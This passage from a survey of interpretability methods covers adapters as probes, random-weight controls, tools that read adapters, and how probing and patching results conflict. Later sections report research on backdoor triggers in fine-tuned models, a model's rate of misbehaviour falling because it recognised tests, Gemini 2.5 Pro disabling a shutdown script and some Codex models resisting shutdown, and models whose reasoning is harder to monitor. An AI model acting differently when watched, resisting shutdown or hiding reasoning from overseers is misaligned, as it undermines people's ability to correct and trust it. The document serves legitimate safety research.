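A mask multiplies each weight or neuron by 0 or 1, so it can only remove parts of the model. In 2021, Cao, Sanh and Rush used masks to find parts of a language model that perform linguistic tasks. Their masks were more accurate than an MLP probe on pretrained models and less accurate on models with random weights. This pattern is desirable because a probe should find information in the model instead of learning the task.

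Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, test whether a model computes a particular variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. They train a mask over the neurons in one attention or MLP block so that the block's outputs are similar for inputs with the same value of the variable and different for inputs with different values. A penalty keeps the number of active neurons small. They then test the outputs on new inputs with a classifier trained on only one example of each value, and remove the selected neurons from the full model to see whether its behaviour changes.

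In one experiment, a small transformer learned to compute $a^2-b^2$ modulo 113, which it could do by subtracting the squares or by multiplying $a+b$ by $a-b$. The masks found $a^2$ and $-b^2$ in the attention block, but not $a+b$ or $a-b$, and linear and nonlinear probes gave the same result. A second model learned two tasks that each used one shared variable and one variable of its own. Only nonlinear probes could also decode the variable that the current task didn't need. Removing the neurons for the shared variable ruined performance on both tasks, while removing those for one task's own variable ruined performance on that task but preserved some on the other.

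Masks can also learn the task, because choosing which of several thousand neurons to keep can encode thousands of bits. Earlier researchers found subnetworks of untrained networks that perform about as well as fully trained ones.

ReFT (representation fine-tuning), which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2024, edits activations. Its main version computes

$$h'=h+R^\top(Vh+c-Rh),$$

where $R$ has $r$ perpendicular rows of length 1, and training adjusts $R$, $V$ and $c$. The edit removes the activation's component in the subspace that $R$ defines and puts a trained function of the activation in its place. Distributed alignment search instead takes the new component from another prompt. A successful ReFT edit shows that later layers respond to changes in this subspace, but the new values may be ones that the model never produces by itself.

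LoFiT (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) selects 3–10% of a model's attention heads for a task, then trains a vector to add to each one's output. On seven tasks, it performed about as well as LoRA while training 20 to 200 times fewer parameters. Using heads selected for a different task tended to work less well, so the choice of heads matters, not just the number of trained parameters. But the selected heads may not be the ones the model normally uses for the task. Similarly, Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not located them.

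### Reasoning with a rank-1 adapter

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used LoRA to study what changes when a model learns to reason at length. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. Their adapter made a rank-1 update to each of the seven attention and MLP matrices in every layer, and it had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

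| Benchmark | Original model (%) | Rank-1 LoRA (%) | Full fine-tune (%) | Gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 |

The 73% is imprecise, because AIME has only 30 problems and the adapter solved just three fewer than the full fine-tune.

At rank 1, the adapter computes a single number for each matrix, so its entire state at one token is 448 numbers. Ward and colleagues had a language model describe the texts on which each number was largest. The language model classified 22% of the numbers as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for the adapted model's MLP neurons. One number responded to "Wait", which R1 often writes before reconsidering a step. A sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 numbers gave about 2,000 features,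 62% of which seemed to have one clear meaning.

Removing the adapter's updates to all MLP matrices made the model worse than the original on one of the three benchmarks. The model still beat the original without the attention updates. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) reports a similar result with an adapter for a text-based household game. The model won 90% of 60 games with the whole adapter, 92% with only the MLP updates and 77% with only the attention updates.

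The descriptions of individual units are less well supported than the adapter's overall effect. Ward and colleagues found that steering the model with single adapter directions had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to keep backtracking. The descriptions therefore show when a unit is active but not what it contributes.

The adapter's small size relative to the model is also weak evidence that it learned little from its 1,000 examples. It has more than 8 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, roughly what small transformers can store, it could hold about 2 megabytes, as much as the text of several novels.

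Experiments with fewer examples and smaller models provide better evidence. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on as few as 29 of R1's solutions substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out reasoning text fell. If the examples taught reasoning from scratch, one might expect the smaller models to benefit too, but larger models may also be better at learning from a few examples.

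### How few parameters are enough

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. LoRA can't train fewer numbers than one row and one column per matrix, so they introduced TinyLoRA, which computes

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top .$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W$, which splits the matrix into input and output directions and a strength for each pair. TinyLoRA keeps only the two strongest pairs. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices that recombine them, and training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. Many weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so the whole adapter can be as small as one number.

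Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, after fine-tuning that trained only 13 parameters. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, which is far too little to store a general procedure for solving such problems, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed to solve them.

It is less clear how much the model improved, because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's accuracy as 76% in one comparison and 88.2% in another, which puts the gain at either 15 percentage points or about 3. Part of the larger gain may come from producing answers in the expected format. Results across six maths benchmarks are more convincing. The average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. However, the figures for the original model and full fine-tuning come from another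 paper.

The 91% came from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers. Training the same 13 parameters on written solutions gave only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that written solutions make the model learn many details that don't matter for the answer, while a reward carries at most one bit per attempt and is always relevant. The number of parameters a behaviour needs therefore depends on the training method, and a failed adapter doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

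Morris and colleagues also suggest that training may mainly teach the model to write longer answers, which is known to help with maths. Another possibility is that Qwen saw similar problems during pretraining, which would help explain why it needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama for the same performance. If so, the adapter may partly bring out memorised material instead of a general ability to reason.

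Plotting performance against adapter size is more informative than testing one size. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The results followed a logistic curve across tasks and model families. An early rise in the curve suggests that the pretrained model already had the ability. If performance rises only at large sizes, it is more likely that the model learned the ability during fine-tuning.

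The success of random parameters also limits what we can learn about mechanisms from an adapter. *Neural Thickets* reports that many small random changes to the weights of large pretrained models produce specialists in various tasks, whereas changes that do this are very rare in small or poorly trained models. If many different updates have the same effect, the directions in any one adapter may be arbitrary.

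### Does fine-tuning reuse mechanisms or create them?

Researchers have to compare a model's internals before and after training to find out whether an adapter relies on an existing circuit. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues did this for entity tracking, using a task in which the model is told which object is in which box and must then name the contents of one box. They compared Llama-7B with fine-tuned versions, including some that had improved at the task after training on arithmetic. All the models mainly used the same circuit, which tracks the position of the correct object. Patching activations from a fine-tuned model into the original showed that the improvement came mostly from better handling of this positional information.

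This is good evidence of reuse because the experiment examined the circuit itself. However, it covers only one task, and the fine-tuning didn't target that task.

*Reusable Low-Rank Subspaces Explain Why Cross-Modal Transfer Adapts with Tiny Updates* supports reuse in a very different setting, adapting a language model to forecast time series. The pretrained activations were already concentrated in relatively few dimensions, and fine-tuning mostly redistributed them within those dimensions. Models with random weights first had to build such a compact representation.

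Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, found that the layers that matter most in the original model also tend to matter after LoRA training, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.89. This is also consistent with reuse but doesn't establish it, because their main importance score comes from intervening on a layer's whole output, not just on the part that the adapter changed. The same layers would score as important even if the adapter did nothing.

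They also found that MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect, even though they trained adapters only on the query, key and value matrices of the attention heads. The frozen MLP layers were responding to changes made by attention. An adapter can therefore have most of its effect outside the weights it changes.

Some researchers argue that LoRA also creates new directions. Wang, He and Ling (*From Behavior to Geometry*, 2026) trained adapters to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. They report that new directions separating the meanings appeared in the middle layers, concentrated at the tokens that matter for the task. This would explain why the adapted models did well on familiar kinds of text but transferred poorly to others.

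In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on the difference between the adapted model's activations and those of the original Gemma-2-9B, then compares each feature with its closest match among 16,384 features of the original model. The average cosine similarity was 0.071, which Prasanth K interprets as weak alignment, slightly above a chance level of zero.

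The comparison picks the best of 16,384 matches, so the baseline should be the best match expected by chance, not zero. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the best match for a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.067, and the median in the paper is 0.066. The features could be new, but the result would be the same if most of them were rarely active and had stayed close to their random starting directions. The difference in activations also includes the frozen layers' responses to the adapter, not just the adapter's own contribution.

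*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of new directions in the weights. It compares the singular value decompositions of weight matrices before and after training. LoRA added strong new singular vectors, which the paper calls intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning did not. Shrinking these dimensions made the model better at predicting its pretraining text and barely reduced its performance on the new task. Some of what LoRA adds is therefore a side effect of the method, and researchers who study only LoRA could mistake it for part of the new skill.

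An adapter could add a direction that no earlier text produced strongly and still reuse an existing circuit, because the new direction could activate that circuit. To show this, researchers would have to trace the adapter's output into the frozen components and test whether those components do the same job as before.

### Why an adapter's units are not unique

It is tempting to interpret each of the $r$ numbers in $Ax$ separately, as one would a neuron. At ranks above 1, these numbers are largely arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $M$ with $r$ rows and columns,

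$$BA=BM^{-1}MA=(BM^{-1})(MA).$$

An adapter with matrices $MA$ and $BM^{-1}$ changes the model exactly as one with $A$ and $B$ does, but its intermediate activations are $MAx$ instead of $Ax$.

Take a rank-2 adapter in which the rows of $A$ are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the columns of $B$ are $b_1$ and $b_2$. Its update is

$$b_1a_1+b_2a_2=b_1(a_1+a_2)+(b_2-b_1)a_2 .$$

Suppose $a_1$ detects equations and $a_2$ detects the word "Wait". In the second version, the first unit responds to both. The model behaves the same in both versions, so whether a unit is easy to describe may depend only on how training happened to split up the update.

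At rank 1, $M$ is a single number, so the two directions are fixed except for their length and sign. This is one reason researchers often choose rank 1 when they want to interpret adapters. But the single direction must then carry everything fine-tuning changes in that matrix, so it may still mix several functions. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, also point to a problem with interpreting how rank-1 adapters develop. Earlier work linked a rotation of the output direction during training to the point at which a model became broadly misaligned, but others later saw the same rotation when training on harmless data.

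Their own proposal, TopKLoRA, keeps a higher rank but lets only a few units act on each token:

$$\Delta Wx=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\text{TopK}_k\big(\text{ReLU}(Ax)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, 8 of 64 units could be active at once. Mixing two units would now change which ones are selected, so the units are unique except for their order and a common scale. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the adapter doesn't learn to reconstruct activations. It trains only on the task, so its units exist because they help change the model's behaviour.

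Masiak and colleagues tested it on models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular tag. They searched for a set of units that was necessary for the behaviour (removing the set eliminated it) and sufficient for it (keeping only the set preserved it). When the adapter covered nine layers of Gemma-2-2B, this set contained a median of 7.4% of the units, compared with 69.4% for ordinary LoRA. Removing the set preserved 98% of the adapter's improvement in instruction following, compared with 28% for ordinary LoRA.

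The control was to remove a random set of units of the same size as the set the search had chosen. This left the TopKLoRA backdoor mostly intact in five of six settings. For ordinary LoRA, it usually removed the backdoor in five of six, so the units the search had chosen were not special.

In another test, the researchers let the backdoor examples update only the first 8 of the 64 units in each adapter. A median of 98% of the units the search found were among these, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. When the examples could update only the first two units of each adapter, the share fell to 39%, still far above the 3% expected by chance. Several different sets of units could often produce the same backdoor, so unique units don't guarantee a unique circuit. The method also required knowing the tag in advance, and Masiak and colleagues did not try to interpret the individual units.

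### Random weights, random labels and full fine-tuning

Some abilities come from the architecture and not from pretraining. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings and the unembedding of two-layer transformers, leaving all other weights random. With 1,024-dimensional activations, these models reached 100% on four tasks: adding modulo 199, finding the value that belongs to a marker in a list, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. They also developed attention patterns similar to those of induction heads.

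The embeddings trained for modular addition alone contain about 400,000 numbers, so the trained part was not tiny. But the attention and MLP layers were untrained and still performed useful steps once the inputs had the right form. Getting a pretrained model to do such a task with a small adapter therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned how to do it during pretraining. To check, researchers can train the same adapter on a randomly initialized copy of the model and measure how much better the pretrained one does.

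Models with random weights were much worse than fully trained ones at storing facts. When Zhong and Andreas trained smaller models to memorise arbitrary associations, the one with random weights learned 4.5% of them, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained one. The random-weight control therefore matters most when probing for simple procedures.

Random labels test whether the adapter can memorise, as Hewitt and Liang's control task does for probes. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that separates memorising from learning something general. It uses the same kind of online code as Voita and Titov's probes:

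$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big].$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum measures how much generally useful information training has put into the parameters.

Suppose a model starts out guessing on 1,000 yes/no questions, with a loss of 1 bit each, and ends with a test loss of 0.1 bits. If its loss drops to 0.1 after 10 examples, the excess description length is $10\times0.9=9$ bits. If the drop comes after 500 examples, it is 450 bits. With random labels, the loss on unseen examples never falls below 1 bit, so the excess stays around zero even if the model later memorises every label.

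*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and tasks. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. But learning the answer format can also reduce the loss quickly, so a small number of bits may only mean that the model has learned the format.

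Comparing an adapter with full fine-tuning on the same data shows how much performance is lost by training only the adapter. If a tiny adapter recovers nearly the whole gain, as in Ward and colleagues' experiment, little of that gain required large changes to the weights. If it falls short, the rest of the gain may require new learning, or the adapter may be hard to train. *Bits That Count* estimates how much information an adapter can absorb and uses this to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. This could help distinguish between the two explanations.

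### Tools that read an adapter

An adapter contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so reading it could reveal what a model learned even when the training data is secret. The simplest approach is to translate the adapter's main output directions into vocabulary words, as the logit lens does for activations. *From LoRA to Language* tried this on three adapters for the household game. In all three, most of the game's command words ranked first in at least one layer and direction. Because there are so many layers and directions to search, a top rank for a particular word is weak evidence of what distinguishes one adapter from another.

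Other tools learn to interpret adapters from many examples. They must account for the fact that different matrices $A$ and $B$ can represent the same update. *W2T* (2026) first converts each adapter into a form that doesn't depend on how the update was split into $A$ and $B$, then trains a network on these forms. One of its datasets contains 10,000 adapters trained with different settings for the same set of science questions, and the network has to predict each adapter's accuracy from its weights.

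Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead get a fine-tuned model to describe its own changes. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with many copies of a model, each fine-tuned in a known way. They then train one additional LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these copies, makes the model correctly answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" The same adapter has to work for all the copies, so it can't just memorise one answer.

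The main test used 4,760 rank-1 adapters, 4,660 for training and 100 for testing. Each adapter made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only if the message contained a secret code. On a five-point scale for how well the answer matched the true topic, the method averaged 4.76. Asking the fine-tuned model directly scored 1.21, and guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Guessing worked about as well as the method only when the questions included the secret code.

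The method also scored at least 4.58 when an invisible character replaced the code, a kind of trigger that was not in its training data. It worked on adapters of higher rank and on a fully fine-tuned Gemma model, but less well on a fully fine-tuned Qwen model. Each model had one hidden topic and the method answered one fixed question, so the results don't show that it could describe an ordinary fine-tune with many effects.

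*LoRAcles* are language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. Their developers trained up to 100,000 adapters on small sets of documents, then trained the LoRAcles to answer questions about those documents. The LoRAcles achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours, and could sometimes describe the meaning of a backdoor's trigger. However, they often invent details and detect only the most prominent changes.

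The reader model may also produce a plausible description from its general expectations rather than from the adapter. In one test, a *LoRAcle* for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B predicted the correct description best when given the matching adapter, worse with random noise and worst with an adapter from a different model. It therefore uses the adapter's weights, although individual statements in its descriptions can still be false. Researchers can check a statement by prompting the fine-tuned model for the behaviour it describes.

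## What each method assumes and why results disagree

Different methods often seem to contradict one another about the same part of a model. A probe may find a property in an activation even though patching that activation has no effect, and noising may rank an attention head near the bottom while denoising ranks it near the top. Many of these results are compatible because the methods measure different things.

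### One small network

The network has an input $x$ that is either 0 or 1, three hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0.9x,\qquad h_3=x,\qquad y=\max(h_1,h_2).$$

The output always equals $x$. Either of the first two units alone can produce nearly all of it, and the third, $h_3$, is not connected to it. In the clean run, $x=1$ and the units are 1, 0.9 and 1. In the corrupted run, $x=0$ and all three units are 0.

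| Test | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | Can a classifier read $x$ from this unit? |
| Gradient of $y$ at $x=1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | How fast does $y$ change if this unit changes slightly? |
| Noising: fall in $y$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | How much does $y$ need this unit while the others work? |
| Denoising: rise in $y$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | How much of $y$ can this unit restore alone? |
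| Circuit of this unit only | 100% | 90% | 0% | How much of $y$ remains if everything else is ablated? |

The gradient with respect to $h_2$ is 0 because $h_1$ is larger, so a small change in $h_2$ doesn't affect the maximum. Noising $h_1$ lowers the output only to 0.9, because $h_2$ is then the maximum. Noising both lowers it by 1, ten times the sum of the separate effects. The separate denoising effects add up to 1.9, although denoising both raises the output by only 1.

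Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, in which the effect happens if the cause does and doesn't happen if the cause doesn't. Denoising roughly tests the first condition and noising the second. $h_1$ meets the first condition but largely fails the second, because 90% of the output remains without it.

Denoising and the circuit test agree exactly because they are the same experiment in this network. Both set one unit to its clean value and leave the others at 0, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

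Gradient-based estimates can be far off here. Attribution patching predicts that noising $h_1$ will lower the output by 1, but the actual drop is 0.1. Methods that divide the whole output among the units also disagree with each other. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives $h_1$ the full score of 1, while Shapley values give $h_1$ 0.55 and $h_2$ 0.45. Because only two units matter, each Shapley value is the average of that unit's noising and denoising effects.

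Suppose a researcher who wants the network to output $2x$ adds a term $wh_3$ to the output, freezes everything else and trains only $w$. Setting $w=1$ solves the task. This shows that $h_3$ contains useful information and that one new connection can use it, but the original network never used $h_3$. Training $w$ would also succeed if $h_3$ had any other nonzero weight, so it would work on a randomly initialised copy too.

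### What each method takes for granted

| Method | Unit of analysis | Baseline or contrast | Linearity | Independence of parts | Strongest claim from a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One activation | Control labels or an untrained network | The property lies along a direction | Not needed | A linear classifier can read the property here |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned direction | Texts on which the feature is inactive | Activations are sums of a few directions | Features add up | This direction is active on texts of this kind |
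| Gradient salience | Input token | A tiny change, or a chosen baseline | The output is roughly linear over the change | Often assumed when adding scores | Changing this token slightly changes the output at this rate |
| Activation patching | Activation, head or layer | A second prompt, an average or noise | Not needed | Needed to add up effects | On these prompts, this swap changes the output by this much |
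| Direction swap | Direction or subspace | A source prompt | The variable lies in a linear subspace | The swap leaves other variables alone | In the tested swaps, later layers respond as if the variable had changed |
| Circuit search | Nodes and edges | Values that replace the ablated parts | Needed if gradients estimate the effects | Assumed when scoring edges one at a time | Under this ablation, these parts reproduce the behaviour |
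| Fine-tuning as a probe | Added parameters | The unchanged model, or the same adapter on random weights | Depends on the adapter | Not needed | A change this small is enough to produce the behaviour |

Changing only the baseline can change a result. Suppose the researcher ablates units of the small network by setting them to their averages over both inputs, which are 0.5 for $h_1$ and 0.45 for $h_2$. With everything ablated, the output is 0.5 instead of 0, while the circuit $\{h_2\}$ still gives 0.9. On the normalised scale, the circuit recovers 0.4 of a possible 0.5, so its score falls from 90% to 80%.

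The unit of analysis limits what a search can find. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers can easily test every neuron separately, but $n$ neurons form $2^n$ groups. To find a direction that combines several neurons, researchers need a tool such as a classifier or an autoencoder, so a claim about the direction also depends on the assumptions behind that tool.

### When probing and patching disagree

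Combining a probe with patching gives four possible results:

| | Patching changes the output | Patching has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe succeeds** | The activation may carry the property to the output | The model doesn't use the property here, or has a backup |
| **Probe fails** | The property has a form the probe can't read, or the patch changed something else | No evidence that this activation matters for the property |

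Even if a probe can decode a property from an activation and patching that activation changes the output, the model may not be using that property. Patching replaces the whole activation, so the output may depend on something else that differs between the prompts. For example, replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" changes the country, but also the kind of building and its age. To narrow down the cause, researchers can patch only along the probe's direction or choose prompts that differ in fewer ways.

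If the probe succeeds but patching has no effect, patching in the other direction helps distinguish a backup component from an unused one. In the small network, noising either $h_2$ or $h_3$ has no effect. Denoising gives 0.9 for $h_2$, which is a backup, and 0 for $h_3$, which is unused.

A feature may also be active on one prompt but affect the model's answer only on others. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in the same collection of research updates as Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved lens, studied two learned features that were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and promoted words like "green". Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing. The second feature's strongest connections led to features for hex codes, the six-character codes for colours in web pages. When the researchers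 asked for the hex code of green instead, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from green's code to blue's.

They then tested whether such connections help predict which feature matters. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. Only one feature per group affected the answer when steered. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked that feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature. This improved to 0.381 when it also saw which features each one feeds into, and to 0.355 when it saw the words each one promotes as well. Ten groups is a small sample, but the first score suggests that the usual way of describing a feature does little to help predict whether it will affect a given answer.

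Conversely, a probe can fail where a patch succeeds. Suppose a unit is 0 when $x=0$ and randomly either 1 or −1 when $x=1$, and the output is the unit's absolute value. If both values of $x$ are equally common, a linear probe for $x$ can be at most 75% accurate, because no single threshold separates 0 from both 1 and −1. Yet patching the unit's value from one input into another always makes the second input's output match the first's. An MLP probe could recover $x$ perfectly. If even a flexible probe with plenty of data fails, the patch more likely worked through some property other than the one probed.

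Finally, both tests may fail even though the model uses the property. The information may be at a different token position or spread over many components, as in the language-switching model that Kulumba and colleagues studied.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

A probe would also read $x$ perfectly from the small network before training, provided the network's weights aren't zero. Méloux and colleagues call this kind of result a "dead salmon", meaning that an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to have no relevant mechanism. Besides the known cases with salience maps, probes and causal abstraction, they cite a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in randomly initialised transformers. Exhaustive searches of tiny random networks have also found circuits and algorithms that fit those networks.

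They also produced their own version of the dead salmon result by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and computing the principal components of each layer's activations. Some components correlated significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether the review was positive. As with the original salmon, they expect a standard correction for multiple comparisons to remove these correlations. A correction doesn't remove effects that are real but unrelated to training. For example, sentiment can still be predicted from a word like "terrible" after it has passed through random layers.

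Their remedy is to apply the whole method to many randomised networks and compare. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained model, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T^{(b)}$ is the score on the $b$-th of $B$ randomised ones, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat p=4/101$, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just below 0.05.

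Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks each:

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | Every layer clearly better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of a place | Pythia-160M | Every layer clearly better | Final layers significantly better |

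The first result undermines the claim that beating chance shows learning. It doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the trained model's advantage grew in later layers and a test can fail to detect a real difference.

The location experiment randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers improved on it slightly. The difference between trained and random layers was about 25 standard deviations of the random results, so it is almost certainly real, but reporting only the p-value would hide the fact that most of the location information was already in the embeddings.

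What you randomise determines what the test can show. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered at all, and randomising a single block tests whether that block's training did. You can also shuffle the labels or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Several of these options need no retraining and take little compute, even for large models.

Even when an explanation passes such a test, other explanations may fit the same model equally well, which Méloux and colleagues consider a deeper problem. In the small network, the circuits $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_1,h_2\}$ both reproduce the output perfectly, and a preference for simplicity would select $\{h_1\}$, which leaves out the backup. More data from the same test can't distinguish the two circuits, but a different intervention can. If the researcher sets $h_2$ to 0.9 while $x=0$, the network outputs 0.9. The circuit $\{h_1\}$,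 in which $h_2$ has no effect, predicts 0, so only the larger circuit passes.

Méloux and colleagues prove the same for a network with two identical routes. They acknowledge that in a large model, where backups may operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. They recommend reporting all the explanations that fit, instead of choosing one, until someone finds those interventions. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

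### How complete an explanation has to be

In the small network, which units matter also depends on the purpose. A probe on $h_3$ is enough to detect when $x=1$, even though the network doesn't use $h_3$. Suppressing the output requires knowing about both $h_1$ and $h_2$, because removing the perfectly faithful circuit $\{h_1\}$ would leave 90% of the behaviour in place.

Many researchers hoped to avoid such surprises by reverse-engineering models almost completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly gave up this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should pick a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

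Their main example of what went wrong is their own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. They measured progress by how accurately a given number of active features reconstructed the activations. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but they couldn't say what a smaller, nonzero error meant or how small the error had to be. They learned much more from practical tests, such as whether the features helped detect harmful requests.

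Nanda and colleagues take their main example of success from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of the model to do this. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the vector could in principle also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour directly, but they doubt that it did. One check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length and see whether the rate rises as much.

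Researchers sometimes needed no access to the model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems on a computer that would shut down before it had finished, and sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with this clarification, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

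Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic in December 2026, towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But one of the reasons, which almost reverses the lesson from Gemini, is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, reading the text will often not be enough, and researchers will need tools that inspect activations, even if those tools are incomplete.

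Critics worry that the pragmatic approach will crowd out research driven by curiosity. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that curiosity drives the most important scientific advances, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should pursue basic science, but disagree among themselves about how many. They want reverse-engineering to be one approach among several. Barez and colleagues likewise list the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as two of six research orientations.

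Cammarata, who considers most neurons interpretable, disputes the pessimism behind the shift. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If language models are similar, the disappointing results with autoencoders are weaker evidence against the possibility of full understanding, although the connections between neurons would still need explaining.

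Méloux and colleagues think interpretability researchers need better statistics, whether they believe a model implements one true algorithm or judge methods by their usefulness. Those who believe in one true algorithm need evidence that rules out the alternatives, while those who focus on usefulness need baselines and error estimates, since a practical benchmark can produce false positives too.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to DeepMind's post, argues that research on model internals has overhead that black-box methods avoid, so judging both by the same practical results favours methods that score well on benchmarks over those that improve understanding. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which it says fails on both counts because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

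This is a good reason not to trust a single description, but a weaker reason not to use the method to find leads. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they checked the leads with independent methods, such as other interpretability tools and variations of the prompt.

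## How newcomers are taught these methods

Newcomers to interpretability have to learn both the techniques and what they can conclude from each result. Courses differ in which of the two they teach first. In spring 2026, Northeastern taught a graduate course called Neural Mechanics (Northeastern University, 2026), and Stanford taught CS 221M. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) is a graduate reading group. ARENA is a five-week programme in London that trains people for AI safety work and spends one week on interpretability.

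| Course | Starts with | Continues with | Final product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Mechanics | Logit lens, steering | Geometry of activations, patching, probes, input attribution, circuits | A team's research paper |
| CS 221M | Input attribution, probes | Steering, causal abstraction, mediation analysis, automated search | One figure from a published paper, re-implemented |
| Berkeley reading group | What interpretability is for | Patching, steering, causal scrubbing, causal abstraction, autoencoders | None |
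| ARENA | Building a transformer | Induction heads, the indirect-object circuit, probes, autoencoders, attribution graphs | A one-week project |

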